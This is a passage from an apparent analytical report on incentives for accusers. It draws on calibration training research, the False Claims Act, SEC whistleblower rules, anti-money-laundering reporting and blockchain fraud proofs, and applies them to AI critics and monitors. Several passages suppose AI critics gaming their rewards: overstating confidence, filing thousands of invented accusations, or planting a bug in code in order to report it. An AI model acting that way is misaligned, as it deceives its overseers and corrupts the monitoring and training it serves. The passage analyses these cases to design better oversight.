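Training a model to respond to such penalties proved difficult. In an early attempt, the model abstained about equally often whatever penalty its instructions stated. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a common step in training. The algorithm has the model try each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the result only if the attempts include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions,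 which rarely happened. A developer training a critic this way could therefore raise the penalty for false alarms ninefold and see little change in how often it makes accusations.

He and colleagues left out the division. As the threshold in the instructions rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model abstained on rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the penalty, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90% target.

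Without the division, the largest penalties can dominate training, since t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. He and colleagues gradually reduced this effect by multiplying all the rewards for a given threshold by a factor that shrinks as t rises. By the end of training, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, so the break-even probability was still t. They also show that adding up these rewards over all thresholds and doubling the total gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

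Tan and colleagues also tested a rule with unlimited losses, which comes from adding up the original penalties. In theory, the rule gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but a model trained with it solved only 33% of the easiest problems in one math collection, compared with 53% for a model trained only for correctness.

### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained their model on reading questions, then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, math, science and common sense. Its calibration error averaged 0.21, which was much better than its 0.40 before training or the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness, but seven times as high as on the original task. The model was often overconfident. When it gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its stated probabilities tended to add up to more than 1.

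Errors of this size matter most to an accuser near the threshold. If the accuser overstates a charge's 5% chance of success by 21 percentage points, the charge appears to have a 26% chance and passes a 20% cutoff. Under the version of the quadratic rule with that cutoff, the accuser loses only about 2 points on average, while the recipient spends 40 on checking.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also trained a model with a Brier-score reward. The model's calibration error fell from 42 to 16 percentage points on trivia questions but stayed at about 33 on grade-school math, which it was not trained on. Still, the model got better at telling its right math answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, it was more confident in the right one 67% of the time, up from 54%.

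A recipient can use such rankings even if the numbers are wrong. If charges with a stated confidence of 80% have succeeded half the time, the recipient can read 80% as 50%. This requires a record of settled charges of the same kind, which planted faults could supply for a code critic. This correction doesn't help with a new accuser or a new type of fault.

Confidence training seems least reliable when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. On a test of obscure facts, the larger model trained by He and colleagues fell an average of about 37 percentage points short of the accuracy stated in its instructions.

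Researchers are still refining these methods. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier-score reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cutoff by comparing a model's recent answers to many questions, and rewards the model for placing right answers above the cutoff and wrong ones below. All these methods train a model to rate its own answers. They may well work for critics too, since an accusation is a kind of answer, but none of these experiments tested them on accusations against another system.

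### When the accuser has other motives

A scoring rule can keep an accuser's stated probability honest even if the accuser also benefits from winning. Suppose it receives an outside benefit b whenever the adjudicator upholds the charge. If it states probability s and its true estimate is p, its expected gain is 2ps − s² + pb. The last term doesn't depend on s, so the accuser still does best by stating p. But the benefit gives it an incentive to file weaker charges and to try to influence the adjudicator.

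The accuser's stated probability is also a forecast of the ruling, which may differ from the truth. If the adjudicator upholds 70% of true charges, as in the earlier example, an accuser that is certain of its charge should state 70%. When a vote decides the ruling, the rule rewards an accurate forecast of the vote.

Honesty breaks down if the benefit depends on how confident the accuser sounds. A company might immediately suspend a supplier that an accuser is 90% sure has cheated, but leave a 10% suspicion for later. If the supplier is a rival, the accuser then gains by exaggerating. Suppose this gain is hs, whatever the ruling. The accuser's expected total is 2ps − s² + hs, which is highest at

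s = p + h/2.

Suppose a fully confident charge brings an outside gain of 60 points, so h is 0.6. The accuser then overstates its confidence by 30 percentage points. If it invents a charge, it states 30% confidence, gains 18 points from the harm to its rival, and loses 9 when the charge fails.

Raising the stakes reduces this profit but never removes it. If the designer multiplies all the payments by ten, the accuser claims 3% instead of 30%, gains 1.8 points from the harm and loses 0.9 to the penalty. The quadratic penalty is negligible for very weak claims, but in this example the outside gain starts at the first percent. An AI system could therefore profit from filing thousands of weak, invented accusations.

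Removing bets below 0.20 does not solve the problem, even if recipients ignore claims below that level. An accuser who invents a charge and gives it a 30% probability then loses only 5 points and still gains 18. The designer can make this unprofitable by adding a fixed stake of slightly more than 13 points, which the accuser loses whenever a charge fails. Adding a fixed reward four times as large for charges that succeed keeps the threshold for honest accusers at 20%. But somebody has to fund the higher rewards, and the designer has to guess how much the accuser gains from harming its rival.

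Higher rewards for reporting faults also give a critic more reason to create them. Todasco's predictors could not affect the answers they bet on, but a coding agent that can edit the code it reviews could plant a bug and then report it with complete confidence.

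## The False Claims Act: paid accusers and penalties for frivolous suits

The False Claims Act is a US law that lets private people sue those who cheat the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call these suits qui tam, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues on the king's behalf as well as their own. Congress passed the act during the Civil War to fight corruption in military supply, and strengthened it in 1986. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties, so one successful suit can earn the accuser millions. If the suit fails, the accuser normally pays only their own costs, but the court can make them pay the defendant's too if the suit was frivolous.

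### How a suit proceeds

Under section 3730 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the accuser files suit in the government's name and gives the government substantially all the evidence they have. The court keeps the complaint secret for at least 60 days, even from the defendant, while the government investigates. The court can extend that period for good cause. A false accusation at this stage wastes the government's time but does the accused little harm.

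Once someone has filed a suit, only the government may bring a related one based on the same facts. Courts also generally dismiss suits that repeat what the news media or federal reports have already disclosed, unless the accuser is an original source of the information. The act therefore pays little for accusations that give the government no new information, much like a bug bounty that refuses duplicate reports.

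The government then decides whether to join. If it does, it runs the case, and the accuser receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds, depending on how much they contributed to the case. If it declines, the accuser may pursue the case alone and receive 25% to 30% of any proceeds. In either case, a losing defendant also pays the accuser's reasonable legal costs.

After declining to join a suit, the government can still join later for good cause. It can also have the suit dismissed over the accuser's objection, provided the accuser has had the chance of a hearing. A federal appeals court upheld such a dismissal in November 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. According to Willett (2026), Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration and lost her job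 the same day. The government at first declined to join her suit, then stepped in to end it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence.

The government can therefore stop a case that isn't worth the cost of verifying, much of which it would bear. But it could also use this power to stop a sound accusation that embarrassed it.

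Accusers also can't drop a suit without the written consent of the court and the Attorney General. This makes it harder to file a suit and then take money from the defendant to abandon it.

An employee who sets up a fraud and then sues over it is like a coding agent that plants a bug in order to report it. If the accuser planned and initiated the fraud, the court may reduce their share of the recovery, and if they are convicted for their part in it, they get nothing. Congress did not bar everyone involved in a fraud from collecting, perhaps because participants often know the most about it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) judged that between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers they studied had been complicit in the wrongdoing.

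The court may penalize a bad accusation by ordering the accuser to pay the defendant's reasonable legal fees if the government declined the case, the accuser pursued it and lost, and the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. A 2019 ruling excerpted by the legal research company Alexi defines a frivolous suit as one whose result is obvious or whose arguments are "wholly without merit". A vexatious suit has an improper purpose, such as annoying or embarrassing the defendant.

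### What the accuser can win or lose

Suppose a clinic has overcharged the government by $4 million. Three times that is $12 million, before additional penalties. The accuser spends $300,000 pursuing the case, and the clinic spends $800,000 defending against it.

| Outcome | Accuser's net result |
|---|---|
| Wins after the government joins | +$1.8 million to +$3.0 million |
| Wins alone | +$3.0 million to +$3.6 million |
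| Loses alone, with a reasonable case | −$300,000 |
| Loses alone, with a clearly frivolous case | As much as −$1.1 million |

An honest accuser who carries on alone and expects the minimum share breaks even with a 9% chance of winning (0.3/3.3). If every loser had to pay the clinic's fees, the accuser would need a 27% chance to break even. Honest accusers with chances between 9% and 27% therefore still have reason to sue under the act, but would stay silent under that rule.

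The fee rule has little effect on people who sue only for the reward, because a suit with a 1% chance of success would lose about $267,000 on average even without it. The rule matters more for accusations meant to harm the defendant. If a rival clinic would gain $500,000 from the damage to the defendant, a hopeless suit earns the rival $200,000 after its own costs. If the court is more than 25% likely to make the rival pay another $800,000 under the rule, the suit loses money on average.

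The rule applies only to accusers who continue without the government, so somebody who files and hopes that the government will take over doesn't risk the penalty. If preparing the complaint costs $20,000 and the minimum share is worth $1.8 million, filing breaks even at about a 1.1% chance of success. During the secret period, the act therefore works much like a bug bounty that requires no deposit.

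Lawyers provide some of the missing restraint. Those who work for a share of the award earn nothing for their time if the case fails, so they have a reason to turn away weak cases.

Ancient Athens used the jury's vote count to distinguish reasonable failed prosecutions from abusive ones. Any citizen could bring certain public prosecutions, and large juries decided them without deliberating. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes was fined 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for a skilled worker, and could lose the right to bring such cases again. With 501 jurors, a prosecutor who lost with 200 votes paid nothing, while one who lost with 90 paid the full fine. In 330 BC, the orator Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes in a case aimed at his rival Demosthenes, and he left the city. The court didn't have to investigate the prosecutor's motives separately, but the fine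 depended on how persuasive he was.

Whistleblowers who file frivolous award applications with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) risk losing future rewards rather than their own money. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and they don't have to sue. Under a rule adopted in 2020, it can permanently bar someone from seeking awards after three or more frivolous applications. A frivolous application doesn't count if the applicant withdraws it after a warning.

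This bar targets people who claim a reward for cases they did nothing to bring about. They can still send tips, and an honest tip that leads nowhere doesn't count against them, although lying to the SEC is a separate offense. A one-time accuser loses nothing by being barred, but the bar is a threat to people who file applications in bulk. It is also harder to escape than curl's bans were, because the SEC must know who people are before it pays them.

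### Record recoveries and a constitutional challenge

Accusers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record, set a year earlier, was 980. Accusers filed 31 in fiscal 1987, the first year in the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. Settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025 also set a record, at more than $6.8 billion. More than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits filed in that year or earlier.

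The government has not collected all of this money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson.

Accusers received only $330 million, or about 6% of the qui tam recoveries, although the usual legal minimum is 15%. The National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) suggests that some awards may not be final, or that more of the money came from claims the accusers had not made. Leaving out the Janssen verdict raises the share to about 9%, so unpaid judgments may explain part of the gap. An accuser who expects to wait years for payment should value the reward less, which raises the break-even probability.

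The act faces a constitutional challenge. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" against letting private people represent the government in court, and two other justices expressed sympathy (Morrison Foerster, *True Facts About False Claims*, 2026). Defendants took up the argument, including those sued by Clarissa Zafirov, who had accused medical providers of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, the public health insurance program. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled against her, holding that accusers like her exercise the power of government officers without having been properly appointed.

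On September 1, 2026, an appeals court overturned that ruling, holding that qui tam accusers are not officers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). But it sent the case back for the Florida court to decide whether the act takes executive power away from the president or interferes with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. Private accusers can still sue for now, though Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts.

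### Rewards, sanctions and mistaken courts

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017; journal article 2021) models how severe the sanction for a fabricated report must be. In the model, a firm decides whether to break the law. An employee sees what it did and decides whether to report it, truthfully or not. A court then convicts an innocent firm with probability a and acquits a guilty one with probability b, both below one half. The employee earns R if the court convicts and pays S if it acquits.

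An employee of a guilty firm gains by reporting if

(1 − b)R − bS > 0, or S/R < (1 − b)/b.

An employee of an innocent firm gains by inventing a charge if

aR − (1 − a)S > 0, or S/R < a/(1 − a).

The scheme works if employees report guilty firms but not innocent ones, so the ratio of sanction to reward must satisfy

a/(1 − a) ≤ S/R < (1 − b)/b.

The table applies the formula to a $3 million reward in several hypothetical courts. The baseline court has the error rates used earlier for an adjudicator who makes mistakes.

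| Court | False charges upheld | True charges rejected | Sanction needed to stop fabrication | Sanction that silences honest employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 30% | $158,000 | $7.0 million |
| Stricter standard of proof | 1% | 45% | $30,000 | $3.7 million |
| Looser standard of proof | 20% | 10% | $750,000 | $27 million |
| More accurate | 2% | 15% | $61,000 | $17 million |
| Unreliable | 40% | 45% | $2.0 million | $3.7 million |

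Larger rewards need tougher sanctions because only the ratio of sanction to reward matters. At the baseline court, a reward of $50 million requires a sanction of at least $2.6 million, more than most employees could pay. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards require criminal penalties. An AI operator with few assets also could not pay such a sanction, and courts cannot imprison a model.

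A stricter standard of proof discourages fabricated reports, but it also discourages honest ones, since the court rejects more of them. Only greater accuracy improves both limits. At the unreliable court, a sanction of $1 million would not deter fabricated reports, and one of $4 million would deter everyone from reporting. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore advise against whistleblower rewards in countries with weak courts.

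The reward has to be large enough to make up for retaliation by the employer, which is often hard to prove. Suppose that retaliation costs the employee $500,000 and that the sanction is $200,000. At the baseline court, an honest employee needs a reward above $800,000, compared with about $86,000 without retaliation. Fear of retaliation also deters fabricators, but not those who have already left the firm, and the higher reward tempts those former employees more. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57% to 67% of their cases. The False Claims Act offers reinstatement and double back pay to victims who qualify. Jackson's claim failed because the court found that she had not adequately alleged that her complaints were protected or that her employer knew they were.

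So far, the model has assumed that every employee whose charge fails pays the sanction. In practice, punishing someone for perjury takes another trial, which Buccirossi and colleagues add to the model. Suppose the second court convicts 40% of fabricators and 2% of honest accusers who lost. At a reward of $3 million, the sanction must now exceed $395,000 instead of $158,000 to deter fabrication, because many fabricators escape conviction. But honest employees would keep reporting until the sanction reached $350 million. The second ruling almost removes the conflict between deterring fabrication and not silencing honest accusers, at least for people who care only about average outcomes. The False Claims Act's test for frivolous suits serves a similar purpose at lower cost, since the same judge applies it.

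In the model, the employee always knows whether the firm is guilty. Many real accusers and most AI critics lack that certainty, so whoever makes a second ruling must also decide how to treat carelessness. An AI critic that reports a 5% suspicion as a certainty has overstated its evidence, though it hasn't invented any.

Buccirossi and colleagues also consider employees who offer to keep quiet for money. At the baseline court, a guilty firm facing $12 million in damages expects to lose $8.4 million if an employee reports it, not counting legal costs. An employee who would receive $3 million for winning and pay $300,000 for losing expects to gain about $2 million by reporting. Both do better if the firm pays the employee, say, $5 million not to report. Even an innocent firm expects to lose $600,000 from a false charge, so it may pay an employee who threatens to make one.

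In the model, when the sanction equals the reward and blackmail costs the employee nothing, the reward must exceed 1.75 times the damages, or $21 million, to prevent payoffs by guilty firms at this court. Beri and Baker want the reward to stay below the firm's penalty, because otherwise a firm and an employee could stage a violation and split the surplus. No reward satisfies both conditions. The reward shares under the False Claims Act make staging a violation unprofitable, but a guilty firm could still pay off an employee before anyone files. Buccirossi and colleagues recommend against requiring employees to report internally first, since that gives guilty managers a chance to make an offer.

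### How common fabricated reports are

Buccirossi and colleagues say that fabricated reports do not seem to have been a major problem in the United States. They rely mainly on the agencies' experience and give no count of them. They also cite Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who studied frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where the False Claims Act offered rewards, such as health care, and 14% elsewhere. The study is good evidence that rewards bring out true reports, but it doesn't measure false ones.

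The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and rewarded 47 people, according to figures cited by Beri and Baker. That is about one award for every 530 tips. A tip without an award isn't necessarily false, since it may repeat something the SEC already knows, concern a small violation or belong to a case that is still open.

Beri and Baker's 30 cases can't supply the missing number, because they include only whistleblowers who succeeded. They do show that someone with a bad motive can still make a good report. At least a third of these whistleblowers seemed to have a grudge, and at least 87% had moral reasons, whether or not they also had a grudge.

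Beri and Baker argue that compliance depends on how often false reports succeed, not on how many people file them. If courts often punish innocent firms, obeying the law protects a firm less, so it has less reason to obey. This argument comes from earlier economic work by Yehonatan Givati, not from the 30 cases.

In an example based on the Buccirossi model, $12 million in damages is at stake, and a reported firm has to pay with probability a if it is innocent and 1 − b if it is guilty. A firm that is reported only when guilty will commit a fraud if it gains more than $12(1 − b) million. If employees report it whether or not it is guilty, it expects to pay $12a million even when innocent, so the threshold falls to $12(1 − b − a) million.

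| Court | Fraud pays above, if employees report only guilty firms | Fraud pays above, if employees report every firm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $8.4 million | $7.8 million |
| Unreliable | $6.6 million | $1.8 million |

Even universal false reporting weakens deterrence only slightly at the baseline court, but it removes most of the deterrence at the unreliable one. The same calculation applies to a code generator in training. If its critic accuses everything and the adjudicator is often wrong, sound code receives little more reward than faulty code.

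But the argument covers only compliance, and somebody still has to read the reports that fail. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 SEC employees sift the tips, which would mean 500 to 830 tips per employee each year. They recommend a larger staff for a whistleblower office devoted to AI. If AI systems multiplied the number of weak tips by ten, a perfectly accurate office would need ten times the labor or start missing true reports.

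### When two accusers are better than one

Requiring a second accuser seems likely to reduce false alarms. The monitor described earlier catches 90% of faulty programs and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. When one program in a hundred is faulty, about 19% of its flags are correct. If two such monitors make independent mistakes, a program that both flag is faulty about 84% of the time, and requiring both flags still catches 81% of faulty programs.

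A second monitor helps mainly when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms, precision is only about 29%. Copies of the same model could easily share that many mistakes.

A two-accuser rule also changes how people behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) studies a manager with two opportunities to commit an offense, each seen by a different witness. Some witnesses hold grudges and might accuse falsely. Witnesses are worse off for making an accusation, and more so if the manager is acquitted and can retaliate.

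Suppose the judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse. A manager who commits one offense has little to fear from a single witness, but a second offense would make two accusations much more likely, so the manager commits at most one. A witness who sees an offense can infer that the other witness saw none and will probably stay silent, so accusing looks dangerous. A witness who saw nothing has more reason to expect the other to accuse, and a grudge can then be enough to prompt a false accusation. True accusations become rarer relative to false ones, and the manager is more likely to commit at least one offense.

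The alternative is to let each accusation add equally to the chance of conviction. Witnesses then depend less on each other and their reports carry more information, but the manager sometimes commits both offenses. Pei and Strulovici show that the better rule depends on how common grudges are and how many wrongful convictions society accepts. If T is an index that rises as grudges become rarer, and w is the largest acceptable share of wrongful convictions, counting each accusation separately is better when

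T > 1 + (1 − w)/(2w).

T must exceed 5.5 if one wrongful conviction in ten is acceptable, but only 2 if one in three is. The two-accuser rule is therefore better when malicious accusers are common or wrongful convictions are especially bad.

The difference can be large. With w at 10% and a T of 20, the expected number of offenses is about 0.49 if accusations count separately and 0.90 under the two-accuser rule. These are limits for offenses that bring a small gain compared with the punishment. The second figure is so high because the accusations reveal almost nothing about guilt, so nine convictions in ten can be right only if about nine managers in ten are guilty.

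An accuser who forfeits a deposit when a charge fails is in the same position as a witness who suffers retaliation after an acquittal. Requiring both a forfeitable deposit and two accusers would therefore give accusers a reason to guess what the others will do. In Pei and Strulovici's model, that motive disappears if accusers lose the same amount whatever the verdict, which suggests charging a flat fee when two accusers are required. However, the result concerns witnesses to separate offenses. Two monitors that examine the same program see the same evidence, so a monitor that finds a real fault has reason to expect the other to report it too.

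Adding up separate accusations creates a further problem. If a judge is 80% sure of each of two independent charges, the chance that at least one is true is 96%. A judge who requires 90% certainty would acquit on each charge alone but convict on the combined probability. An employer might reasonably act on the combined probability. But Pei and Strulovici show that if people know accusations are added up this way, the witnesses face much the same incentives as under the two-accuser rule, and the judge may no longer be justified in being 80% sure of each charge.

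### Banks that report too much

Banks must tell the authorities about transfers that look like money laundering, and regulators can fine them for failing to report. The only consequence of a false alarm for a bank is usually the work of filing it, and US law protects banks from civil suits over their reports. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, first published in 2007. As fines for failing to report rise, banks start reporting transfers that are less suspicious. At the extreme, they report everything, and the authorities learn no more than if the banks had reported nothing.

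A bank gains by reporting a transfer if pL > c, where p is the chance that the transfer is illicit, L is the fine the bank expects for missing an illicit one, and c is the cost of a report. If L is $100,000 and c is $200, the bank reports any transfer with more than a 0.2% chance of being illicit. If the expected fine is $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Where one transfer in a thousand is illicit, even a randomly chosen transfer is then worth reporting. The code critic that Deng and colleagues penalized for passing faulty programs also shifted toward flagging more.

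Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $1,800 would raise the threshold from 0.2% to 2%. Banks would pay the fee on true reports too, but the fine for not reporting would still give them a reason to file the serious ones.

Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, would score the warnings instead. Each bank states the probability that a transfer is illicit, and later earns credit according to the Brier score, with more credit for early warnings. The credit could reduce the bank's regulatory penalties. A bank that believes three transfers are 60%, 70% and 80% likely to be illicit expects 2.39 points if it says so, before any weighting. If it understates each probability by a fifth, it expects about 2.33. (The paper gives 2.357, but its formula gives 2.330.)

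Ni and colleagues designed this scoring method for banks that report too little because warnings trigger costly investigations and reveal information to competitors. They tested how honest reporting affects detection, using 1.4 million synthetic transactions, of which fewer than 1% were illicit. Detectors built from honest reports missed 10.4% of illicit transfers, compared with 19.8% when the banks understated their suspicions. But they also flagged 5.7% of legitimate transfers instead of 4.1%. If 1% of transfers were illicit, each additional illicit transfer caught would come with about 17 more false alarms. The researchers decided when the banks were honest, so the test doesn't show whether scoring would make banks honest.

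Scoring could also stop defensive reporting, but only if banks lose credit for false alarms. As written, Ni and colleagues' credit formula applies when a transfer is confirmed as illicit. If the coordinator never scores legitimate transfers, a bank earns the most credit by reporting every transfer as certain to be illicit. For a transfer with a 2% chance of being illicit, this would earn about 25 times as much credit on average as reporting 2%. The regulator would therefore have to investigate a random sample of transfers, including ones that no bank had flagged, and score the legitimate ones it found. If it checked one legitimate transfer in a hundred but confirmed every illicit one, it would have to count each legitimate result a hundred times for honest estimates to earn the most credit.

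## Blockchain slashing and challenge bonds: accusations checked by code

A regulator has to investigate a transfer to find out whether a bank's warning was right. On some blockchains, a program can check an accusation in a fraction of a second because the accusation contains all the evidence needed.

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. Its validators lock up at least 32 ether and earn more by running software that votes on new blocks of transactions and occasionally proposes one. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, lists three offenses: signing two different blocks for the same turn, casting two different votes for the same checkpoint, and casting a vote that "surrounds" another of the validator's votes, for example by linking checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 9 after linking 4 to 5.

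In each case, the validator has signed two messages that contradict each other. The two messages together prove the offense, because nobody without the validator's private key can forge its signature. Anyone can collect the messages and send them to the network, where the proposer of a later block includes them. The other validators' software then checks that the signatures are genuine and that the messages conflict. If so, the software automatically slashes the offender, taking part of its locked funds and removing it from the network.

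This accuser doesn't need a stake. If somebody submits two messages that don't conflict, the software rejects the charge before it can affect the accused. The harm H of a false charge and the verification cost V are both close to zero, so the earlier formula for the right stake, R(H + V)/(B − V), also gives about zero. Any larger stake would only discourage people with good evidence. As with the crashes in DARPA's contest, the accuser's motives don't matter. Only the proposer risks anything, because a block containing an invalid charge is itself invalid and earns nothing.

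The software can detect a contradiction but not the reason for it. In eth2book's *Part 2*, Benjamin Edgington says he knows of only one slashing that followed an attack. As far as anyone can tell, all the others happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. Those accusations were true, but the operators were careless rather than malicious.

### Penalties and rewards for a slashing

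Ethereum's *Electra* specification sets both the initial penalty and the reporting reward at 1/4,096 of the offender's balance. These rules took effect on May 7, 2025 (Modali and Natale, *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*, 2025). They still apply because the next upgrade has no date yet for the main network (EconoTimes, *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation*, 2026).

A slashed validator also loses ether for missing its duties during the 36 days it takes to leave. Halfway through, it pays a correlation penalty, which grows with the amount of ether other slashed validators held. The validator loses a fraction 3S/T of its own balance, up to all of it, where S is the total balance of validators slashed within 18 days before or after its own slashing, and T is the total balance of all validators. The table shows the amounts in ether for the smallest and largest validators,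 assuming a total of 33.3 million ether. The figures for missed duties come from *Playing it Safe*, a staking company's guide.

| | 32-ether validator | 2,048-ether validator |
|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | 0.0078 | 0.5 |
| Missed duties | 0.057 | 3.65 |
| Correlation penalty, isolated offense | 0.0001 | 0.38 |
| Correlation penalty, 1% of all ether slashed | 0.96 | 61 |
| Reporting reward | 0.0078 | 0.5 |

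An isolated offense therefore costs a small validator about 0.065 ether, or 0.2% of its balance. If validators holding a third of all ether commit offenses together, as they might in an attack on the network, each loses its entire balance. Because the program can't detect malice directly, it uses the number of offenders as a proxy, since carelessness rarely produces thousands of them in the same month.

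The reporting reward goes to the proposer who puts the evidence in a block, not to whoever found it. The specification has a provision for paying the finder separately, but the network doesn't use it. As eth2book explains, a proposer could copy the report and claim to have found the offense. Unpaid volunteers find contradictions by comparing new votes with many old ones.

One volunteer is enough, as long as someone keeps watching for offenses. An economics paper claimed that many offenses had gone unnoticed. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, a reply named after that paper, disputed one of the alleged cases after checking it against the blockchain's records, and reported that others had not been able to verify the claims either.

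### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Two messages can prove a contradiction but can't show whether somebody carried out a long computation correctly. This matters for rollups, which are networks that process transactions more cheaply outside Ethereum and then post the results on Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, a posted result stands unless somebody challenges it in time.

Arbitrum One is a rollup of this kind. Under the dispute rules described in Arbitrum's *BoLD*, anyone who wants to post results must first lock up a bond of 3,600 ether. A result becomes final if nobody objects within 6.4 days. A challenger objects by putting up a bond behind a different result.

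Suppose a result depends on 1,024 steps of computation, and the proposer, the person who posted it, falsified step 700. The challenger has rerun the transactions and got a different result. Both sides state what the computer's memory contained after step 512. They agree, so the first error came later. They compare step 768 and disagree, so the error lies between steps 513 and 768. After halving the range ten times, they agree about the memory after step 699 and disagree about it after step 700. A program on Ethereum runs that single step, and the side that got it wrong loses its bond.

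The proposer can't escape by lying about the earlier steps as well. That only moves the disagreement, because a false result must at some point fail to follow from the step before it. (In practice, both sides post short digital fingerprints of the memory instead of its contents.)

Halving also keeps the cost of verification low. *Fraud Proof Protocols* estimates that a simplified version of BoLD would need 26 halvings and one final check, costing about 1.3 ether in network fees. Twenty-six halvings can isolate one step among 67 million.

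A bond of 3,600 ether would deter almost everyone from making a challenge if a jury or a reviewer made the ruling. In Arbitrum, a program makes the ruling, and an honest challenger can rerun the transactions to learn the correct result before risking anything, knowing the program will reach the same one. But the challenger still has to raise the money. Arbitrum lets people pool funds for a bond, which helps small participants. Large participants still lose potential earnings, since 3,600 ether could earn about 108 ether a year at 3% interest. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* describes payments meant to make up for this loss.

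The honest side can also lose if it can't get its moves onto Ethereum before the deadline. An attacker might pay the people who assemble blocks to leave those moves out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* models an attacker with a $10 billion budget, roughly what the attacker could steal from Arbitrum. The defender would need at least $12 million to outbid the attacker often enough, or $5.6 million under a variant of the rules. That is a small fraction of the attacker's budget, but far more than the 1.3 ether an uncontested dispute would cost. For an honest challenger with a 3,600-ether bond, even a 1% chance of losing this way means losing 36 ether on average.

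### Losing a dispute on purpose

An attacker can use an accusation to do harm even if they lose the dispute. People who move funds from Arbitrum back to Ethereum have to wait until the result that includes their withdrawal is final, and Arbitrum warns that a dispute delays all pending withdrawals. Somebody who wanted to hurt the network or its users could start a dispute just to cause that delay.

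Under Arbitrum's earlier rules, challenges ran one after another, so an attacker willing to lose several bonds could prolong the delay. BoLD runs challenges in parallel within a fixed period, according to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*. A last-minute challenge now adds at most about a week, for a total of no more than two weeks.

Because the delay is limited, we can estimate the losses the bond has to cover. If people could otherwise earn 5% a year on their money, a week's delay costs them about 0.1% of the amount they are withdrawing. A forfeited bond of 3,600 ether therefore covers the losses on withdrawals of up to about 3.75 million ether. This deters someone who gains less from the delay than its victims lose, but not a competitor willing to pay more than the bond to damage Arbitrum's reputation.

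A wealthy attacker could also make many false claims at once, hoping the honest side runs out of money. Arbitrum therefore set the bonds so the attacker must pay ten times as much as the defender. It estimates that defending against an attack with $1 billion in bonds would take about $100 million. The defender would get this money back, and the attacker would lose the full $1 billion. A higher ratio would protect the defender better but would also make claims more expensive for both sides.

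### The verifier's dilemma

These rules ensure that an accuser who has found a fault can prove it, but they give people little reason to look for one. Suppose that one result in 1,000 is faulty, that reporting a fault earns 100, and that checking a result costs 1. Checking then earns 0.10 on average, a tenth of what it costs, so nobody who cares only about money would do it. But if nobody checks, cheaters won't be caught. This is called the verifier's dilemma, and it gets worse as people cheat less. With these payments, checking pays for itself only if at least 1% of results are faulty.

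Li, in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, asks what happens if both sides anticipate this. An attacker gains g by cheating and pays a penalty T if a challenger is checking. Checking costs the challenger c and earns a reward t if there was an attack. There can be no stable outcome without attacks, because challengers would then stop checking and attacks would become profitable. Instead, each side acts unpredictably. Attackers attack with a probability a that leaves challengers indifferent between checking and not checking, so

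at = c, or a = c/t.

Challengers check with a probability m that leaves attackers indifferent, so

mT = g, or m = g/T.

If checking a result costs 1 and catching an attack earns 100, attackers attack 1% of the time. If an attack gains 50 and the penalty is 200, challengers check 25% of the time, so 0.75% of results contain an uncaught attack.

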